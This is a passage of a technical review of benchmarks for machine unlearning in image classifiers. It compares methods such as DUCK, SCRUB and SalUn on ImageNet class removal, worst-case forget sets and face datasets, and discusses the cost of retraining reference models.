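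They also warn against relying on one score. In the 1,000-airplane test, they ran several versions of the membership attack on SalUn. The version that uses the model's confidence classified 99.3% of the forget images as unseen, while the version that uses only whether the model's answer is correct classified none as unseen. For the retrained model, the figures were 13.7% and 6.6%.

### Forgetting classes that matter to the test

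Kim and colleagues moved from CIFAR to ImageNet-1K and removed 100, 200 or 300 of its 1,000 classes. Their main network was a ResNet-50. Besides the output score AGL, they computed a representation score, AGR, on three other image collections: Office-Home (65 kinds of everyday objects), CUB (200 species of birds) and DomainNet-126 (126 classes in several visual styles).

AGR is the product of two numbers. The first is the CKA similarity between the unlearned and retrained models' representations of these new images. The second is one minus the gap between the two models' nearest-neighbour accuracy, where each new image gets the most common label among the five labelled images with the most similar representations. H-LR is the harmonic mean of AGL and AGR, so a method has to do well on both to score highly.

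Choosing the forgotten classes at random makes a high AGR easy to achieve. If a random 100 classes include a few birds, dozens of other bird classes remain, and the retrained network learns almost the same features from them. With random classes, the original model, which has forgotten nothing, already has an AGR of 0.81 (calculated from the published figures), where a perfect score is 1.

Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the ImageNet classes most similar to those in one of the other collections. They averaged the representations within each class, both in ImageNet and in that collection, and compared the averages by cosine similarity. For Office-Home, for example, they chose the ImageNet classes nearest to its 65 classes and then the 35 next most similar.

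The choice of classes to forget makes a large difference to what retraining removes. The original ResNet-50 had a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 43.4% on the bird species in CUB. Retraining without 100 random classes reduced this to 36.9%, while retraining without the 100 most bird-like classes reduced it to 23.9%. The original model's AGR fell to 0.56 in the bird test, which leaves more room to distinguish real forgetting from no forgetting.

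The table gives the H-LR scores when 100 classes are forgotten. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forget image its most likely label among the retained classes. DUCK moves the representation of each forget image towards the nearest centre of a wrong class, and SCAR does something similar with a different distance measure. Contrastive unlearning pushes forget images away from their own class.

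| Method | Random classes | Classes like Office-Home | Classes like CUB | Classes like DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUCK | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| SCAR | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| SCRUB | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| SalUn | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
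| Random labels | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The paper's text calls pseudo-labelling the best method, but DUCK scores the same or slightly higher in every column. Contrastive unlearning drops from third place to last on the bird-like classes. SCRUB, which did well in many CIFAR tests, fails whenever the classes are chosen for their similarity.

Even the two leading methods leave much of the information about the forgotten classes in the model. When the task was to forget the 300 most bird-like classes, nearest-neighbour accuracy on CUB was 14.0% for the retrained model, but 35.8% for pseudo-labelling and 32.7% for DUCK. Pseudo-labelling's retain and forget accuracies were nevertheless all within two points of the retrained model's.

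Contrastive unlearning's drop in accuracy may have more to do with tuning than with the choice of classes. Kim and colleagues tuned each method on random classes and reused those settings for the similar ones. With 100 bird-like classes removed, contrastive unlearning's test accuracy on the remaining classes was 46.2%, 28 points below the retrained model's. With 200 removed, it was 73.5%, less than a point below, and with 300 it was equally close. If the similarity of the classes were the problem, accuracy should not recover when more of them are removed, so the settings for 100 random classes were probably too aggressive for 100 similar ones. SCRUB's accuracy on the remaining classes stayed below 6% whether 100, 200 or 300 bird-like classes were removed.

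Scores can also depend on the network. On random classes, fine-tuning scored 0.79 with ResNet-50 but 0.13 with ConvNeXt-T, which still labelled 79.4% of the forget set correctly after fine-tuning. Pseudo-labelling scored 0.89 on both. The architecture may not be the only cause of the difference in fine-tuning scores, because the ConvNeXt-T started from weights pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and the ResNet-50 did not.

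### Forget sets chosen to be difficult

A more systematic approach is to search for the forget set that is hardest to forget. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, give every training image z_i a weight w_i, which is 1 if the image belongs to the forget set and 0 if it does not. For a forget set of m images, they look for the weights that minimise

Σ w_i ℓ( θ_u(w); z_i ) + γ‖w‖², with Σ w_i = m

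where ℓ is the loss and θ_u(w) is the network after unlearning the selected images. A low loss means that the network still labels those images correctly. The search lets the weights take values between 0 and 1 and alternates between two steps. It unlearns the current selection, then shifts weight towards images that the network still gets right. About 20 rounds are usually enough.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a retrained model misclassified 5.28% of a random forget set containing 10% of the data, and none of the images in the worst-case set. The table gives the gap to the retrained model, averaged over accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets and the result of a membership attack. CF-k fine-tunes only the last few layers.

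| Method | Average gap, random forget set | Average gap, worst-case forget set |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 2.31 | 1.72 |
| CF-k | 4.36 | 0.08 |
| Random labels | 4.38 | 24.88 |
| Boundary Shrink | 6.84 | 37.22 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 |

SCRUB moves from last place to second and SalUn from first to fifth. A few ruined networks probably caused SCRUB's poor result on random sets, since its retain accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 20 points over ten random selections. SalUn's large gap comes almost entirely from the attack, which classified 96.4% of SalUn's forget images as unseen and none of the retrained model's.

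"Worst case" is a slightly misleading name for this test, because the search finds typical images that a network can label correctly without having trained on them, much as it can label babies as people after training on other people. The retrained model then behaves like the original, so a method that does nothing gets a nearly perfect score. This is why CF-k wins, since it misclassified only 0.02% of the forget images on the random sets. The test works well for detecting methods that forget too much, such as those that train on wrong labels, but it cannot detect methods that forget too little.

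Fan and colleagues extend the search for difficult forget sets to whole classes by weighting each class instead of each image, and apply it to ImageNet with ResNet-18. A model retrained without a class never predicts that class's label, so typical images cannot make the retrained reference model look like the original. A class must therefore be difficult to forget for a different reason than a set of individual images. If the loss on a forgotten class stays low, the unlearning method has failed to forget it.

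### Does anyone ask a network to forget frogs?

People who ask a company to delete their data rarely make up a whole class. Cadet and colleagues chose random images for their forget sets because they consider them a better model of requests from an image classifier's users. But one person's photographs are not a random sample either, because they all show the same face.

MUFAC and MUCAC, two face benchmarks from 2023, come closer to such requests. In MUFAC the network predicts a person's age group, and in MUCAC it predicts attributes such as whether the person is smiling. The forget set contains every photograph of certain people. The labels don't include identity, so after forgetting these people the network should still predict many of their age groups correctly, as it would for anyone who wasn't in the training data. The benchmarks have the same structure as the CIFAR-20 test, with people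 in place of sub-classes.

Class forgetting fits face recognition models. Foster and colleagues used photographs of 105 celebrities and removed five people, one at a time. After UNSIR, the model still recognised the removed person in 90.5% of the images on average, while SSD and random labels reduced this to zero. Removing a person is much closer to a real request than removing a class such as frogs, but this test covers only one kind of system.

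The best argument for keeping the small benchmarks is that retraining on them is fast. Kim and colleagues needed 4,667 minutes, more than three days, to retrain one ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that speed, training ten reference networks for a single forget set would take over a month. Foster and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-20 in about seven and a half minutes, so they could train ten references for each of the five sub-classes in a little over six hours. That is enough to measure how much retrained networks vary and to test more than one or two classes. A CIFAR paper that reports only one class and one retrained network doesn't use this advantage, and its data is still unrealistic.
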